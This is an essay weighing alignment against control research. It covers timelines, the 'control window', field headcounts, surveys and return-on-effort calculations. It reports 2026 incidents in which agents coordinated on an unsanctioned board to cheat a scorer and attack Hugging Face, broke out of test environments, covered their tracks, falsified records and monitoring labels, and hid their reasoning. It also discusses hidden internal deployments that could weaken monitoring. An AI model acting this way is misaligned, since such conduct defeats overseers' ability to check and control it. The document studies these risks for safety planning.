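Several critics thought the paper concluded too much. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the paper switches between a technical meaning of incoherence and the ordinary one. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results would also fit an explanation unrelated to the models. According to *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, the measure combines problems with different causes that need different fixes.

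The measure can't settle the dispute between Wentworth and Shlegeris because it doesn't show whether a failure was deliberate. Suppose that a schemer sabotages a task on 5% of attempts, chosen at random, and that each attempt scores 1 for good work and 0 for sabotage. The squared bias is 0.05² = 0.0025 and the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so 95% of the error counts as incoherent. If an honest model made the same mistake every time, none of its error would count as incoherent.

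The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were much more organised. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises what he and two METR researchers found at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, worked together through an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had a general way of cheating on the test, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers.

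The attack looks like an extreme case of apparent-success-seeking. It was too deliberate and sustained to be slop or random error, but the agents seem to have been aiming for a good result on the test, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they had been behaving well in order to gain power later. Better isolation could have stopped them whatever their motives, so containment can help against AIs that aren't scheming, and anyone who counts only scheming will underestimate its value. Shlegeris had told Wentworth that control would cover some threats from AIs that aren't scheming.

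Other cases are harder to classify. In July 2026 Anthropic published four case studies of frontier models from several developers, in which the models did things such as sabotaging code and falsifying labels meant for AI monitoring. Four selected cases can't show how common the behaviour is, but false labels are still worrying for both sides of this dispute because they could mislead safety researchers who don't suspect the model.

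METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies and wants to know what "motives" were behind them and how training produced those motives. The answers would help a funder estimate how much bad research is deliberate. In the example of the nine teams, that estimate determined whether one team or two worked on restraints.

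## How timelines and capability limits change the answer

The nine teams in that example had as long as they needed. A real team has to finish before AI becomes capable of the failure the team is working on, so its value also depends on how soon that will happen and how long the work will take. Many researchers think a short deadline favours restraints and a long one favours foundational alignment research.

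### Why a short deadline seems to favour restraints

Labs could probably restrain AIs sooner than they could align them. Redwood Research thinks labs need no fundamental breakthrough to restrain the first transformatively useful AIs, whereas nobody knows whether learning to align superintelligence will take five years or fifty. A lab with two years left might therefore do best to finish the monitors it already knows how to build. A lab with thirty years left would have time to try another alignment theory if the first failed, and a successful theory might work on systems that no monitor could contain.

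In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) imagined a lab that was about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, by 2027. The lab would follow his advice but accept no more than three months' delay. The 2027 date was close to his median forecast at the time, and he thought that even people who gave AGI by then only a 10% chance should want a plan.

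Hobbhahn assumed that nobody would make a major breakthrough in alignment in the two or three years left, so the lab would have only better versions of its existing tools. At a minimum, it would have to prevent theft of the model and ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research was not scheming successfully. He gave top priority to monitoring, control, security and a better understanding of scheming, and second priority to improving today's alignment training. He compared the whole plan to making sure a car has brakes before considering airbags or seatbelts.

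Even this plan eventually relies on alignment research. Hobbhahn hoped that in less than a year the restrained AI would do safety research that would take humans 100 years, and that the lab would use the results to make the AI's successor safe. His short timeline thus changes when most of the alignment work happens and who does it.

In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd wrote that the replies to Hobbhahn included fairly complete plans for control and interpretability, but that these "only aid and backstop alignment". He wanted plans that got all the way to an aligned AGI if it came soon. On this view, a short deadline makes planning for alignment more urgent, because the restraints may not hold for long. This is a good reason for a lab to decide now what it would ask its restrained AIs to do, but a weaker reason to fund long-range theory, which might not produce results in time.

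A short deadline also helps some alignment research. When dangerous systems are only a few years away, researchers can experiment on models that already resemble them, which they could not do in 2015. A short deadline therefore weakens the case for foundational theory much more than the case for alignment training that labs can test on current models.

### Similar horizons, opposite advice

People with similar forecasts give different advice, so the deadline alone doesn't settle how to allocate safety research. MIRI sought a halt to AI development while Redwood worked on restraints, though both were clearly preparing for roughly the same decade. In the autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers expected AGI in a median of nine years and a mean of 14.6, which was raised partly by one estimate of 52 years. A few months later, Redwood considered the next eight years and said it would put its better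 safety team on control. Redwood's figure was a planning horizon rather than a forecast, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

A third opinion came from the commenter on MIRI's strategy update who brought up the physicists' search for the ether. This commenter thought people could possibly solve alignment within ten years, "perhaps much sooner", and wanted more support for researchers with original approaches.

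These recommendations make more sense when each forecast is combined with a guess about how hard alignment is. Suppose that alignment research has the same chance of succeeding in each year, and that success would take *D* years on average. The chance of success within *T* years is then:

P(success in time) = 1 − e^(−T/D)

Suppose also that doubling the research effort halves *D*. The table gives the chance of success at the current level of effort and, in brackets, the percentage points gained by doubling it.

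| Time left | Success takes 2 years on average | Success takes 20 years on average | Success takes 200 years on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 78% (+17) | 14% (+12) | 1% (+1) |
| 9 years | 99% (+1) | 36% (+23) | 4% (+4) |
| 30 years | almost 100% (+0) | 78% (+17) | 14% (+12) |

With nine years left, doubling the effort adds 23 points if alignment is moderately hard, and very little if it is easy or extremely hard. MIRI's view is closest to the right-hand column, and the commenter's to the middle one. The table also shows that a shorter deadline can increase the gain from extra alignment research. If success takes two years on average, extra effort helps more with three years left than with nine, because the existing researchers would almost certainly succeed within nine years anyway.

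Real research is less regular than this model assumes, and AI may speed it up. The model also assumes that people will recognise success, which a scheming system could prevent. But it shows why a funder can't learn much from a forecast of AGI in nine years without also estimating how hard alignment is.

Even together, timelines and difficulty don't explain why MIRI and Redwood disagree, since both doubted that alignment would be ready in time. They differed over how much useful work a lab could get from AIs that were still weak enough to restrain. Even a very short timeline doesn't have to lead to restraints. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that superintelligence is probably only a few years away, but he would rather extend the deadline through a verified deal between the United States and China to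 slow down than choose work that fits it.

Researchers have come to disagree more about how hard alignment is since 2023. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. Transformer considers some of the biggest problems far from solved.

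Others remain pessimistic. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) compares the work needed with past engineering efforts, such as making steam engines safe, and concludes that researchers will "very likely not" finish in time. According to Fortune (2026), the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks said in September that the field still has no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

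A funder can't easily tell from current models' behaviour who is right. Another commenter on MIRI's update warned in 2024 that the next few years might bring either real progress on alignment or false progress that most people could not distinguish from it. Good behaviour in today's models could reflect either, which makes the estimate that matters most for this decision one of the hardest to check.

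### Timelines and priorities in a 2026 survey

A February 2026 survey gives some evidence of whether people with shorter timelines have different priorities. The organisers questioned people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on extinction and similar risks, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The survey defined AGI as AI able to do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent thought there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. Among the 48 who answered a question about when the chance would reach 25%, the median date was 2030. Several respondents said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had left out physical jobs.

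The organisers asked whether people working on these risks should put more or less effort into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the average answer was −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more effort and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less, as one would expect if urgency affects priorities. But people with shorter timelines also tended to think the overall risk was higher, so their timelines may not be the whole reason. That link was weak (a correlation of −0.25), with timelines accounting for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

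Respondents could also choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety, which came tenth out of 14, well behind advocacy and policy. They may still have thought technical work important, because the question was about additional resources and at least one respondent deliberately favoured neglected areas. The organisers did not ask about alignment and containment separately, so the answers can't show whether a short timeline makes people favour containment in particular. In memos for the meeting, attendees also disagreed about whether getting AIs to do alignment research, which Hobbhahn's plan depends on, was a strategy or merely a hope.

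One critic complained that the organisers had chosen people who mostly shared one outlook, then recommended memos by some leading figures with that outlook before everyone had answered. Respondents most strongly supported more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, which several of those memos had promoted. An organiser accepted that the memos could have had some effect, but said that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent and that many people had probably answered before reading them. The critic also pointed out that some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget while others imagined a larger one, in which case they would have meant different things by "less effort".

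Another critic thought the organisers should have made sure to invite leading dissenters from groups such as MIRI, pause campaigners and academic machine learning. People who expect AGI late in the century are also less likely to become leaders in AI safety. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of the median dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. At the summit, the middle half of the dates for AGI ran from 2031 to 2036. The definitions differ and AI has advanced greatly since 2023, but the contrast suggests that 2033 reflects the views of one community rather than experts in general.

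### The control window

Alec Harris describes how long restraints will be useful in terms of capability rather than years. In *Power-seeking agents will likely be developed*, he expects models to become more focused on consequences, and more inclined to seek power, as companies train them on longer tasks. He has nevertheless argued on LessWrong that extra effort would do more good in alignment than in control.

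His argument relies on the control window, the range of capability in which a system could take over if unrestrained but cannot with restraints in place. He invents a scale on which a misaligned AI needs 200 points to take over when labs use only their default safeguards, and supposes that the most cost-effective control measures raise this to 225. A lab could use a system between 200 and 225 to do alignment research that would otherwise be too dangerous to ask for. The window is more valuable if it is wider and if it extends to higher capabilities, since more capable systems can do better research.

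Harris expects the control window to be narrow. To take over the world, an AI would have to solve many problems that nobody had trained it to solve, so even a 200-point system would be formidable, and each further point of protection would have to hold against a stronger opponent. Alignment researchers, who work on algorithms and training data, don't face such an opponent. Harris thinks people exaggerate how much training hinders these researchers by favouring whatever scores well. He also expects the fairly benign character that models get from imitating human text to survive a lot of further training. He therefore expects the alignment window, the range in which alignment work makes an otherwise dangerous system safe, to be wider and to extend to more capable systems. He concludes that the field should aim for about eight times as much alignment work as control work.

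Harris gives no figure for the width of the alignment window, but we can work out what his conclusion would require. Suppose a control project has a 90% chance of adding its 25 points, for an average gain of 22.5. An alignment project that would add 60 points if it succeeded would need a better than 37.5% chance of success to beat that. A wide alignment window alone therefore does not settle the choice, which again depends on how hard alignment is.

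The speed of progress determines how long a lab spends in the window and how much research it gets done there:

research done = (width of window ÷ monthly growth in capability) × research per month

If capability grows by 5 points a month, a 25-point window lasts five months; at 25 points a month, it lasts one. At the rate Hobbhahn hoped for, 100 years' worth of human safety research in a year, the lab would get about 42 years of research in the first case and 8 in the second. When a timeline is short because progress is rapid, restraints are easier to finish than foundational research, but they are useful for less time. Halving the speed of progress would give the lab as much research time as doubling the width of the window, so a lab that invests in restraints also has a strong reason to slow down while the restraints still work.

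Several people who replied to Harris thought he had put the start of the window too high. An AI too weak to take over may still sabotage alignment research, do deliberately poor work or set up unauthorised copies of itself. If restraints begin to prevent serious harm at 150 points instead of 200, the window is 75 points wide, three times Harris's figure. Restraints aren't necessarily three times as valuable, because preventing sabotage at 150 points is worth less than preventing a takeover at 210. But they may work best early in the window, because the AI is weaker then.

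The replies also suggest that Harris separates alignment from control too sharply. If restraints stop early systems from corrupting alignment research, they are partly responsible for some of its later gains. One reply gave the example of a model that cheats on 10% of hard-to-check tasks, such as alignment experiments, without being a full-blown schemer. Monitoring might reduce that to 2%. In a programme of 1,000 experiments, corrupted results would then fall from 100 to 20. The figures are guesses, but they show how restraints could help alignment researchers long before any AI could take over.

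One commenter was enthusiastic about control because a lab can test it at the critical time and in the setting that matters, and thought much of the work now should prepare for those tests. Harris doubted such tests because a scheming AI may use strategies very different from the ones human testers think of. In another reply, a commenter disputed Harris's view of what a lab has to overcome. When a lab trains a model to be aligned, the commenter argued, training may find ways to score well without giving the model the right motives. If the lab looks inside the model but doesn't train on what it sees, the only obstacle is the model's own efforts to hide. Which obstacle is easier to overcome may change with capability, and none of the replies included measurements that could settle the question.

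### What the incidents of 2026 suggest about the window

Incidents in 2026 suggest that restraints matter well before an AI can take over. According to The Decoder, a METR report published in May documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some broke out of test environments or tried to cover their tracks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had supplied their most capable internal models for the assessment. None of these models had taken over a company, so they were presumably below 200 points on Harris's scale, but they already needed to be restrained.

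The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was much larger. Greenblatt and his METR colleagues found that the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on their message board in less than a week, and that about 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful for the rest. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated.

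This gives some support to Harris, who argues that more capable monitors may not help if they collude with the AIs they're meant to watch. The July agents weren't monitors, but they cooperated on a large scale without being asked to, even though they were far from capable of a takeover. A lab that assumes its agents will act separately could therefore overestimate how well its restraints work.

The incident is weaker evidence about how much good restraints could do, because OpenAI's were poor. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI said that agents can take dangerous actions "in the absence of proper safeguards". It promised tighter limits on internet access, better isolation, more monitoring and a faster response to alerts. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also slowed some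 of its research. In Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a reader asked why the company had not run the tests on machines with no outside connection. If simple measures like that would have stopped the attack, labs were far from the limit of what restraints can do.

Cotra told Axios that relying only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes if they still have the same motives. In August she wrote that, within six months, frontier agents would likely be able to set up and maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company. Such a deployment could draw in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, and might eventually control its AI development. She did not predict a takeover in that time, but if she is right about hidden deployments, the most dangerous part of the range could begin around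 February 2027. That would leave very little time for alignment research that has not yet produced usable methods.

Cotra's forecast depends partly on the agents' motives. The July agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, though she thinks they easily could have. A lab could respond by training agents not to want to cheat, by making a hidden deployment much harder, or both. Cotra wants researchers to develop ways to remove the motive to cheat, along with shared, enforced rules. So in her view, a deadline of months increases the need for both alignment and restraints, and the case for alignment is strong even with hardly any time for new theory.

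The investigation also revealed a limit on human oversight that doesn't depend on whether agents can take over. The investigators had so much material that they had to rely on AI agents to analyze it, including a model that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones reports that they noticed no lies in that model's analysis but weren't confident they would have noticed any. Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time, but expects that to change. People may therefore lose the ability to check what agents did before they lose the ability to shut them down, and restraints that depend on human review would weaken first.

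*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that the companies' strongest internal models were "difficult, if not impossible" to contain or control in tests. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some believed researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Taken literally, the report would put those models near or beyond the top of the control window, at least for the companies' current restraints.

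That probably overstates the evidence. The sources were anonymous and the article gives no test results, so outsiders can't tell whether "impossible to contain" means that a model could escape at will or that it sometimes got past a particular safeguard. But many of the sources were close to the work, and their account fits the summer's incidents. The problems Mills describes are also alignment problems, because models that cheat for higher scores or invent a cover story for their monitors have not learned the motives their developers wanted.

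Those cover stories affect which restraints a lab can rely on. Hobbhahn wanted detailed monitoring of models' reasoning to be the main defence only while that reasoning was readable and honest. Otherwise he would rely mainly on control methods that don't assume people can read it, and use monitoring as a second line of defence. If the internal models now hide their reasoning, a lab following his plan should already be switching to those methods, and people who have worked on monitoring readable reasoning may be more useful on other restraints.

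Some employees and outside researchers have discussed keeping the strongest models inside the companies. This would limit misuse by customers, but it would not prevent the hidden deployment that Cotra fears, which begins inside a company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training. A company that did this would still need strong restraints on its own agents, perhaps stronger than before, because the models it kept back would be its most capable and would probably do much of its research.

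## How much effort each receives and what ratios have been proposed

Harris's case for more alignment work and Redwood's case for more control work both depend on how much of each is already being done, because neglected work often has easy gains left, which raises its marginal return. Nobody has a reliable count. The existing counts all show more alignment work than control work, but the ratio ranges from just over 2 to 1 to about 100 to 1, depending on whether papers or people were counted and which work was classed as alignment or control.

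### Papers

The leading labs had apparently published no papers on controlling untrusted AI by the middle of 2024. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched the companies' websites and a preprint server and collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers mainly by title and abstract, and found none about controlling untrusted systems. 31 papers (39%) were about human feedback, meaning better ways to train models on what people prefer, and 19 (24%) were about interpretability.

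Delaney and colleagues put each paper in a single category, even if it was relevant to several, and could not see unpublished work. Labs have good reason to withhold safety research that could help competitors or show attackers how to defeat a safeguard. The worry about attackers probably applies more to restraints than to most alignment research, so a count of papers may understate work on restraints.

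The zero is also out of date. Redwood's essay on control was six months old when the period ended. Delaney and colleagues named three areas with few or no papers that they didn't expect companies to gain much more reason to study. Control wasn't one of them, which suggests they expected companies' interest in it to grow. That interest had grown by the end of 2025. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), Anthropic had a control team and Google DeepMind had a team working on loss of control. The review lists 22 papers and posts on control from a single year, by people inside and outside the labs.

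Control is still almost absent from the main academic conferences. In 2026 a small team used a language model to classify 55,794 papers by title and abstract. These were all the papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), except those from this year's NeurIPS. The model classed 2,328 of them as AI safety, of which 657 were about interpretability, 457 about alignment training and only 9 about control.

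Taken at face value, that is about 50 papers on alignment training for each one on control. But the same dataset has 199 papers on safeguards and 53 on monitoring, which many people would call containment. It also has 164 on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AIs whose work they can't fully check, which fits better with alignment. Including these gives 621 papers on alignment and 261 on containment, or 2.4 to 1. This broader count probably overstates the amount of containment research, because many of the safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing a model.

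Conference papers are a poor measure of effort on control in particular, because much of the field's work appears as preprints, reports and blog posts. Arb Research counted more than twice as many control outputs from one year as the conferences accepted in nearly eight years.

Safety research as a whole has been moving away from trying to understand models. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. Agent foundations, the theoretical work that MIRI used to lead, fell from 18% to 0.6%. Over the same period, robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. That group includes a great deal of work on attacking chatbots and defending them against their users, so its growth does not necessarily show a shift towards containment. *Whose Safety?* also warns that the shares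 are unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers, and the 2020 percentages are consistent with a total of only 34.

### People

Headcounts come closer to what a funder wants to know, but they involve more guessing. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has the equivalent of about 600 people working full time on technical safety and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The technical figure was about 300 in 2022. The author looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what they call an intuitive guess at its headcount.

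*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts only 11 of the technical FTEs under AI control, ten at Redwood Research and one at the small organisation Luthien. This is far too low, because it gives each organisation a single label. All 40 people listed at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers and all 50 at UK AISI as evaluators, though both organisations had people working on control. The lab figures may also be low. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, rather than the 30 listed. Another noticed that the author kept revising past figures upwards, and suggested that the current total could be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

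Harris adjusted this dataset using his own judgment. He estimated that established organisations had about 750 people doing technical safety work in mid-2026, with about 180 on alignment and 40 on control. The other 530 worked on areas such as interpretability and evaluations. His wider estimate, which included independent researchers, people on fellowships and university groups, was about 1,500 people, with 300 on alignment and 100 on control.

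Arb Research got a very different ratio by counting the staff who train the labs' products. It estimated that over 500 full-time-equivalent staff work on what it calls iterative alignment (repeatedly adjusting a model's outputs until it behaves better) and 5 to 50 on control. It spent only about two hours on each entry, and it qualified the larger figure with "in some sense".

| Estimate | Alignment | Control | Ratio |
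|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, established organisations | 180 | 40 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Harris, including independents and fellows | 300 | 100 | 3 to 1 |
| Arb Research | over 500 | 5 to 50 | at least 10 to 1, perhaps 100 to 1 |

Arb Research also counted more than 100 people working on safeguards such as classifiers that block harmful requests. If those people are counted under control, its ratio drops to between 3:1 and 5:1. So much of the difference between the estimates comes from counting the labs' product work on only one side of the ratio.

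*PSA*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, uses a stricter definition of alignment and argues that hardly anyone is working directly on making superintelligence share human values or follow instructions. It names the Alignment Research Center, a new group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. One commenter thought this was considerably overstated and estimated that a few hundred people work directly on alignment, because lessons from aligning today's systems will probably carry over to stronger ones. Someone who doubts that they will could accept all of Harris's figures and still think the alignment work that matters is more neglected than control.

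### One survey of what is worth funding

The February 2026 summit survey didn't separate alignment from containment, but an earlier one asked about specific kinds of research within each. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical safety work, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents scored areas from 1 to 5 on importance (whether solving an area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant progress). O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages for each area and ranked the 76 areas that had enough ratings.

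| Area | Importance | Tractability | Rank | People who rated importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 | 9 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 15 | 4 |
| Debate (AIs argue and a person judges) | 4.10 | 3.50 | 32 | 10 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows) | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 | 8 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 | 4 |
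| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 | 4 |
| Training on feedback from other AIs | 3.10 | 2.80 | 69 | 10 |

Control ranks above all the alignment methods in this table, mainly because respondents thought $10 million would achieve more there. That fits Redwood's claim that control is tractable. But only four people rated it, and if one of them had scored it a point lower on both questions, it would have fallen from 15th to about 27th. Respondents chose areas they knew, so the four may well have been working on control themselves, but the survey was anonymous, so nobody can check. Mostly or entirely different people rated debate, and they may have scored more harshly.

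Respondents did not find every kind of containment work tractable. They thought access control was extremely important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that security work of this kind needs larger programmes lasting several years. The survey defined "severe harm" as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, which is far less than the catastrophes that worry MIRI and Redwood. An area could therefore score highly for preventing an industrial disaster but do little to prevent an AI takeover.

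### The proposals

In *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, Mark Xu proposed a near 50/50 split between alignment and control among his readers, who were mostly safety researchers. He told those working on alignment that they had about a 45% chance of doing more good by switching to control.

Some who agreed with the figure interpreted it differently. One commenter would have put half of researchers on control if control also included technical governance and demonstrations meant to alert the public. Rohin Shah wanted more work on control but thought Xu's recommendation was too strong.

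In his reply to *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Shlegeris gave 20% of all safety research as a rough minimum for control. He also wanted control to receive a substantial share of the effort to implement safety measures. The headcounts above probably include few of the people who would do that work, such as the engineers who run a lab's monitors.

Harris would reach his ratio of about 8 to 1 in favour of alignment by taking people from interpretability and other fields rather than from control. He also said that being wrong by a factor of two would not be egregious.

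One commenter on his post preferred a ratio of 3 or 4 to 1 in favour of alignment, counting only alignment work aimed at the same fairly near-term systems as control. The commenter favoured alignment partly because AI companies already want better-behaved models, so it is easier to get people to work on that than on control. Another commenter leaned towards 2 or 3 to 1, since control is easier to evaluate and also helps with models that are only slightly misaligned.

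These figures have different denominators, so they can't simply be ranked from most to least favourable to control. Harris's estimate of 750 people at established organisations shows how much the choice of denominator matters.

| Proposal | On alignment | On control |
|---|---|---|
| Harris's estimate of the present | 180 | 40 |
| Harris: 8 to 1, with control held at 40 | 320 | 40 |
| Commenter: 4 to 1 among the same 220 people | 176 | 44 |
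| Commenter: 3 to 1 among the same 220 people | 165 | 55 |
| Xu: 50/50 among the same 220 people | 110 | 110 |
| Shlegeris: 20% of all 750 | not stated | 150 |

Shlegeris's 20% is a bigger demand than Xu's 50% because it is a share of the whole field, while Xu's is a share of alignment and control only. The suggested ratios of 3 to 1 and 4 to 1 would slightly increase the number of people working on control, even though they sound like support for alignment.

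Harris and Shlegeris do disagree. With an 8 to 1 ratio of alignment to control, control would have at most a ninth of the field (11%), even if everyone else worked on alignment. Xu and Harris also disagree, since Xu would move 70 people out of alignment, while Harris would add 140 to it from elsewhere.

Neither change would require anyone to switch fields if technical safety research keeps growing. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that it grows 21% a year. At that rate, 750 people would become about 910 in a year. If all the newcomers went into control, control would have 22% of the total. If they all went into alignment, the ratio of alignment to control researchers would be about 8.5 to 1. But newcomers need people to train them, and the 40 people in control couldn't easily train 160 in a year.

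### What a ratio implies about marginal returns

Under the rule of equal marginal returns, the best split between alignment and control is the one at which an extra person would reduce risk by the same amount in either field. Suppose one more person on control would reduce the risk by three units and one more on alignment would reduce it by two. Moving someone from alignment to control then reduces the risk by one unit overall. As more people move, control researchers use up their best ideas and each new arrival adds less, while each person left in alignment matters more. The gain from moving people eventually falls to zero, and Xu's 50/50 was his guess at where that happens.

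Turning the rule into a ratio takes an assumption about how quickly returns fall. A common one is that each doubling of a field's size brings the same benefit, so that going from 40 people to 80 helps as much as going from 80 to 160. These are logarithmic returns:

total benefit = a × ln(A) + c × ln(C)

*A* and *C* are the numbers of people on alignment and control, and *a* and *c* measure how valuable a doubling is in each. One more person adds about a/A in alignment and c/C in control. Setting these equal gives A/C = a/c. Nobody knows *a* or *c*, but today's ratio can take their place:

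best ratio = present ratio × (alignment's marginal return today ÷ control's marginal return today)

If there are now 4.5 alignment researchers for every control researcher, and an extra alignment researcher now does twice as much good as an extra control researcher, the best ratio is 9 to 1. If the two do equal good, the present ratio is right. A 50/50 split is right only if an extra control researcher now does 4.5 times as much good as an extra alignment researcher.

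Each proposal can therefore be read as a claim about what one more person would achieve, and that claim depends on which of Harris's two headcounts is more accurate.

| Proposed ratio | If the present ratio is 4.5 to 1 | If the present ratio is 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 1 | alignment's marginal return is 1.8 times control's | alignment's is 2.7 times control's |
| 4 to 1 | control's is 1.1 times alignment's | alignment's is 1.3 times control's |
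| 3 to 1 | control's is 1.5 times alignment's | they are equal |
| 1 to 1 | control's is 4.5 times alignment's | control's is 3 times alignment's |

Recommending a ratio of 4 to 1 means asking for more control work under one headcount and more alignment work under the other. The headcounts differ only in whether they include fellows and independent researchers, so advice to do "somewhat more control" or "somewhat more alignment" is safer to act on than a target ratio.

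By this formula, Harris's 8 to 1 depends on his guess, made "on vibes" by his own account, that control researchers would run out of ideas about twice as fast as alignment researchers. He seems to think that an extra person would do about four times as much good in alignment as in control if the two fields were the same size. With logarithmic returns, that alone makes 4 to 1 the best ratio, which is slightly more control than in his estimate of the current ratio. Control's smaller size should multiply its marginal return by 4.5, but Harris only doubles it because of his guess. An extra person would then still do twice as much good in alignment, which brings the best ratio to roughly 8 or 9 to 1. Without the guess, his argument would not support moving anyone into alignment.

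If Harris is right that 8 to 1 is best, moving the same 220 people from the present 180 on alignment and 40 on containment to about 196 and 24 would achieve only as much as hiring four more people at the present ratio. If Xu is right that 50/50 is best, moving them to 110 and 110 would achieve as much as hiring 65 more. Someone who thought Harris and Xu equally likely to be right, and safety work equally valuable overall in both cases, should put about 69% of the 220 on alignment, or 2.3 to 1.

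All of this depends on returns falling smoothly, which Wentworth would deny. In his exchange with Xu, he argued that it is usually better to have a thousand people attack the main bottleneck, each with a low chance of success, than to have them make steady progress on something neglected that isn't a bottleneck. If he is right about where the bottleneck is, then *c* is close to zero and control's small size is no reason to favor it.

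Xu answered that people should consider how fast more work would reduce the risk, not which problem is biggest. He also doubted that anyone could find the bottleneck by reasoning in advance, and argued that control had received so little work that trying more of it would help locate the bottleneck. Wentworth thought people already knew enough to identify it. Xu's answer seems stronger for the first hundred people in a field than for the next thousand, because they would learn most of what they can about whether control is a dead end early on.

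The assumption of logarithmic returns may also be wrong for very small fields. The first few people often have to build tools and agree on how to measure success before anyone can make much progress, so returns may rise before they fall. The formula also assumes that every researcher costs the same. If control researchers are harder to find or more expensive, as the commenter who preferred 3 or 4 to 1 suggests, a funder should equalise the return on each dollar, which would move the best ratio somewhat towards alignment.

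### Why outsiders should allow for what labs do

A philanthropist or an independent researcher controls only part of the total effort, which is why Delaney and colleagues made their count. They feared that funders who ignored the labs' plans would pay for work that was going to happen anyway, and they thought funders might do better to support different research.

Suppose the labs have 153 safety researchers in total, with 144 on alignment and 9 on control (a ratio of 16 to 1), and another 153 work outside the labs. The best split for the outside researchers then depends on the best ratio for the whole field.

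| Best ratio for all 306 people | Outsiders on alignment | Outsiders on control |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 1 | 128 | 25 |
| 4 to 1 | 101 | 52 |
| 1 to 1 | 9 | 144 |

Even on Harris's view, outsiders should then work at a ratio of about 5 to 1, not 8 to 1. Harris accepted this when a commenter raised it, and said that his estimate had not allowed for it and that his ratio was for the whole community, including the labs. On Xu's view, nearly all outsiders should work on control.

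The calculation treats an hour of the labs' alignment work as equal to an hour of the outsiders', which is doubtful. Labs have commercial reasons to make models follow instructions, and most of the 500 people Arb Research counted are doing roughly that. If their work does little to align a system much more capable than people, it should be only a weak reason for an outsider not to study that problem. Outsiders can avoid duplicating the labs' work by choosing control or neglected kinds of alignment work.

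Delaney and colleagues listed three areas they thought likely to progress slowly without outside help. Two bear directly on alignment. These are safety by design, which seeks new kinds of AI that are safe by construction, and model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise flawed to test safety methods. The third is the risks from AIs interacting with one another. The list dates from 2024, however, and is about as dated as the zero for control. Anthropic, for example, has since published work with deliberately misaligned models.

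Labs have also begun to do much more containment work than in 2024. Only they can do some of it, such as installing monitors on their internal agents. An outsider who counted only the labs' alignment work would put too much effort into containment. Outsiders can usefully add research that several labs could adopt, and tests of a company's restraints by people who don't work there.

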